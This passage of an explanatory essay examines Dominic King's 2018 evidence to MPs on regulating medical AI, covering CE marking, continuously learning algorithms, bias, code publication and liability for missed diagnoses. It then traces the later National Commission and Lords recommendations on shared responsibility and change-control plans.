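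The doctors were general physicians, and Park reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals would normally give cases this hard to specialists or to a team. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) also describes the journal cases as "highly unusual and confusing". A system that does well on them might still order too many tests for somebody with an ordinary headache. The emergency cases partly address this worry, but they too were exercises on past records.

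EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation "did not establish patient outcomes". MAI-DxO therefore has strong evidence of accuracy but falls short of the deployment at scale and robust clinical evidence of a positive impact that King asked for in 2018. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Park reports that it has begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned.

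## How did he say medical AI should be regulated, and who should answer for errors?

Without being asked, King told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that "we absolutely support strong regulatory approaches to any healthcare technology", because systems that could help patients would hurt them if companies built them badly. When he left medical school in the early 2000s, surgeons everywhere were taking up keyhole surgery without this kind of discussion beforehand, and he said that had led to many well-documented problems.

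King thought the UK's existing arrangements were "very strong, particularly compared with other countries", and he did not ask for a new regulator, though he thought the arrangements would have to change along with the technology. He said the ethics boards that approve health research would need training in AI, as they had with keyhole surgery, and he wanted organisations like DeepMind and the Wellcome Trust to help provide it. It is a little awkward for a company to help train the people who decide whether its studies can go ahead, but no MP raised this.

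Carol Monaghan MP asked whether somebody should oversee deals between hospitals and companies. King wanted a mixture of local and national approaches. He said most trusts bought their own software, but the NHS had digital imaging across the country because it had taken a national approach. When she pressed him about companies harvesting data, he conceded that there might be a need for "more central oversight".

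### CE marking and software that keeps learning

Hudson of the MHRA said that software with a medical purpose needed a CE mark, the European conformity mark. To get one, a developer had to show that the software worked as intended, weigh its risks against its benefits, and plan how to find and fix safety problems after launch. In 2018 many developers of algorithms certified all this themselves. Hudson expected new European rules to put such software in a higher risk class, so that a notified body, a private company that assesses devices, would review the evidence. He also told MPs that keeping CE marking after Brexit would be a very good thing.

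The approval system suits software that stays the same between releases. Suppose a company tests an algorithm on the records of 10,000 patients and gets it approved. A year later it releases an improved version, which it tests and gets approved in the same way. At any moment, the evidence on file describes the software the hospital is running.

If the algorithm keeps learning from each new patient, that stops being true. After a few months it may have become more accurate, or it may have picked up a local quirk, such as a ward that always takes its blood tests late. Two hospitals that bought the same product could be running different versions of it. Hudson said of regulating such systems, "I do not think anyone has yet worked out the optimal way". King said this kind of learning was what DeepMind ultimately meant by advanced AI. He agreed it would be difficult to regulate and did not suggest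 how to do it.

Hemingway thought the CE mark was a small part of the matter, even for software that does not change, because patients want to know whether they will be better off. He asked the MPs to think of an algorithm as a drug. Researchers could put some algorithms through randomised trials to see whether patients did better, as the Swedish breast-screening study later did. If a hospital used many algorithms on the same patient, researchers could test them together. Lamb asked if he meant that algorithms should face the same rigour as drugs, and Hemingway called that "a good starting point". He also distrusted the published research, saying, "Every single publication on AI and healthcare that I have ever read is positive."

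Hudson was less enthusiastic. He said the rules should be in proportion to the risk, since medical devices range from walking sticks to implantable defibrillators, and an algorithm would not necessarily need the same testing as a new gene therapy. That is reasonable for software that books appointments, but Hemingway seems to be right about software that guides treatment. The later studies of Streams, which did not randomise patients, show how hard it is to tell what an app has done without a proper trial. But drugs don't change over time, as he acknowledged, whereas a learning algorithm can, so a trial of one could be out of date by the time it was published.

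### Bias, explanation and monitoring

King said that many of the algorithms already in hospitals "treat every patient as being the same". They apply the same rule to a white woman of 18 and a Bangladeshi man of 80 with several illnesses, so they raise false alarms for some people and miss disease in others. An AI system could do better, but only if it learned from a representative sample of patients. He said DeepMind's mammography research with Imperial needed data from several parts of the country and ideally, in future, from abroad.

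Representative data may not be enough. Hemingway said that older algorithms for predicting heart disease had disadvantaged the people at highest risk when they left out social factors. Two patients with the same blood pressure and cholesterol would get the same score, even if one was poor and therefore more likely to have a heart attack. Adding more poor patients to the data does not fix this if the algorithm has no information about who is poor.

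King also told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that, as a clinician, he did not want an algorithm to "spit out a diagnosis to me that I cannot question". He said DeepMind started from the premise that the clinician needed a meaningful explanation, but he did not say what would count as one. An explanation can sound sensible to a doctor without describing how the algorithm reached its result.

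The last safeguard was monitoring. King accepted that DeepMind had to keep checking its algorithms once hospitals were using them. He did not say who else would see the results.

### Whether to publish the code

Monaghan asked whether developers should make their test results public, and Hemingway said yes. Hudson said the MHRA could get everything from a company if a problem arose with a product on the market, but this does little to help a hospital decide whether to buy the product. King said he believed in full publication. The point of announcing a study in advance, as DeepMind did with Streams, was that somebody could ask two years later where the results were.

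He was less keen on releasing algorithms themselves. Martin Whitfield, another MP, asked whether openness conflicted with commercial interests. King acknowledged issues there, but said DeepMind had no "red line" against publishing code and had published some of its most famous algorithms, including AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go. In medicine, though, he was not sure it was "particularly useful just to release them". He said that very few people could understand "hundreds of thousands of lines of code", that he couldn't himself, and that clinicians wanted an explanation of how a system worked. His main worry was that other people might use a released algorithm without the monitoring that DeepMind planned around it.

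He was right that code alone reveals little. A trained system's behaviour depends mostly on the numbers it has learned from data, so a programmer could read every line of the code without discovering that the system misses kidney failure in older women. Finding that out requires running the system on the records of older women whose outcomes are already known.

But this is an argument for giving outsiders more than the code. A company could let independent researchers test the finished system on records from hospitals it has never worked with, without letting anybody use it on patients. King's worry about algorithms loose in the wild does not apply to such a test. His rule about publishing doesn't replace it, because a company can publish every study it does and still never test its product on the patients for whom it works badly. DeepMind brought in researchers from University College London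 to evaluate Streams, so he plainly saw some value in outside scrutiny, but he didn't discuss it when Whitfield asked about openness.

### Who answers for a mistake

Vicky Ford, a Conservative MP, asked who should be responsible when an algorithm fails. Hemingway joked that they would blame King. Hudson said that a developer who had obtained a CE mark "must bear a responsibility for that product", provided that people used it as instructed.

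King told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, "I am definitely not going to take responsibility for everything". He said it would be a different conversation if algorithms were replacing trained clinicians, but he did not see that happening in the foreseeable future. An algorithm would be "one of many inputs to the final clinical decision-maker" and would remain "a clinical decision aid". He added that this did not absolve DeepMind, which had to make sure its algorithms worked and keep checking how they performed. If something went wrong "in that process", he said, "we should be absolutely liable for that."

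On a hospital ward at night, for example, one doctor might be looking after 60 patients while an algorithm reads their blood tests and heart rates and sends an alert when somebody is getting worse. If a woman with a serious infection deteriorates but no alert comes, the doctor, who has found the system reliable for months, may see to other patients first. By the time a nurse notices, the woman could need intensive care.

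By King's account, the company is clearly liable if a bug made the software ignore the patient's latest blood test. If the alert did come and the doctor ignored it for no good reason, the doctor is fairly clearly responsible, since King kept the clinician at the centre of the decision.

Suppose instead that the software had no bug. The company had tested it properly and told the hospital that it catches 90 out of 100 deteriorating patients, and this woman was one of the other ten. Whether the company is responsible depends on what King meant by something going wrong "in that process". If he meant any harmful error, the company pays. If he meant a failure to test and monitor, which is closer to his words, the company has done everything he asked and owes her nothing. Responsibility would then fall back on the doctor, who made a sensible choice about whom to see first.

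The idea of a decision aid is also weaker when the software fails to flag a patient. A doctor who gets a false alarm can examine the patient and dismiss it, but after a miss there is no alert or explanation to review, and the doctor may not know there was a decision to make. Checking all 60 patients anyway would be safer, but the hospital would then gain little from the software.

King also left out the hospital's responsibility for errors. A hospital might have set the alerts to go off less often because staff complained about them, or used the system on children when the company had tested it only on adults. Hudson's condition about following the instructions would protect the developer in the second case, but neither man said what the hospital would owe. Harwich, of the think tank Reform, added a note to the transcript asking what part insurance companies would play in assigning liability.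 King's premise has also become harder to defend, since MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system he later worked on, itself chooses the questions and tests.

### The National Commission's recommendations

Eight years later, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare took up the same problems. The MHRA launched it in September 2025, with a hospital doctor and a GP in charge. Its members thought the confusion over liability was holding AI back, according to its *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. In its final report (2026), the Commission wrote that any technology "has to prove its worth", which is close to what King and Hemingway had told MPs. The government accepted all 44 of its recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but this does not yet change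 the law.

On liability, the Commission included the party that King had left out. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission wants manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and regulators to have distinct duties. A company's sales contract with a hospital should set out which risks each will control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". On the night ward, the contract might require the company to report any fall in accuracy and the hospital to check how staff had set the alerts. If either failed to do so, it would be harder to blame the doctor.

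This still may not help the woman whom the software missed while working as promised. The Commission asked the health department to bring organisations together so that patients can get redress when their care "falls below what is reasonably expected", but her care may not have fallen below that standard. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against negligence claims, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for risks they cannot control. But Medical Protection was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendation on product liability law. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless, but it is unsettled whether software on its own counts as a product. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on liability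 and AI alongside the report.

The Commission also went further than King on monitoring, which he had treated as the developer's job. It wants regular reports on how AI devices perform, a better system for reporting problems, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules. It also recommended public access to safety information, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. Public access would provide some of the outside scrutiny that King did not address, though it falls short of independent testing.

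Regulators now have a more definite answer than Hudson did for software that changes. Lawrence Tallon, who runs the MHRA today, described it to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). When its product is approved, a developer agrees a "predetermined change control plan" that sets out how much the software may change before it needs fresh approval. The plan for the ward algorithm might let it keep learning as long as it still caught 90 out of 100 deteriorating patients in every age group. This deals with much of Hudson's difficulty, but only if somebody measures how many patients the system misses. The Commission asked the MHRA to provide clear ways to authorise changes in advance. It also proposed staged approval, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compared to a learner driver's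 plates. New products would start in hospitals equipped to watch them closely while the evidence built up.

Contrary to Hudson's expectation, Great Britain did not adopt the new European rules, which took effect in 2021, after Brexit. HTN reports that the Commission found manufacturers still placing many AI products in the lowest risk class themselves, which leaves the benefits and risks to patients poorly understood.

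### The Lords report of November 2026

Tallon told the peers that the MHRA had no power to approve medical devices itself. It approves medicines, but private companies assess devices, and most AI products in British hospitals probably arrive with a European CE mark. Lord Winston, who had just seen radiologists using such software, asked whether it was unregulated. Tallon said it was not, but he wanted his agency to make the decisions and choose how much risk to accept. Hudson had described much the same arrangement in 2018, at the hearing where King called the UK's frameworks very strong.

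The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee agreed with Tallon. In *Broken NHS innovation system losing opportunities to ease NHS pressure*, published on 26 November 2026, it recommended giving the MHRA more powers over AI used as a medical device. It also asked for clearer rules on the use of general-purpose language models in healthcare, a problem that nobody raised with King.

Models like ChatGPT are difficult to regulate as medical devices because the rules depend on what a product is for. Tallon told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that if a company sells an AI system for diagnosis, the system must meet the rules for medical devices. Those rules do not cover a doctor asking ChatGPT about a patient if its maker has not marketed it for medical use. Tallon thought doctors should not do this, but he expected people to keep testing the boundaries, especially if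 slow approvals kept better tools from them.

King's account of responsibility also doesn't cover general chatbots. He was speaking for a company that built software for hospitals and promised to monitor it there. If the doctor on the night ward had typed the woman's results into a general chatbot and been falsely reassured, the chatbot's maker would have made no such promise and might not have known that a hospital was using it.
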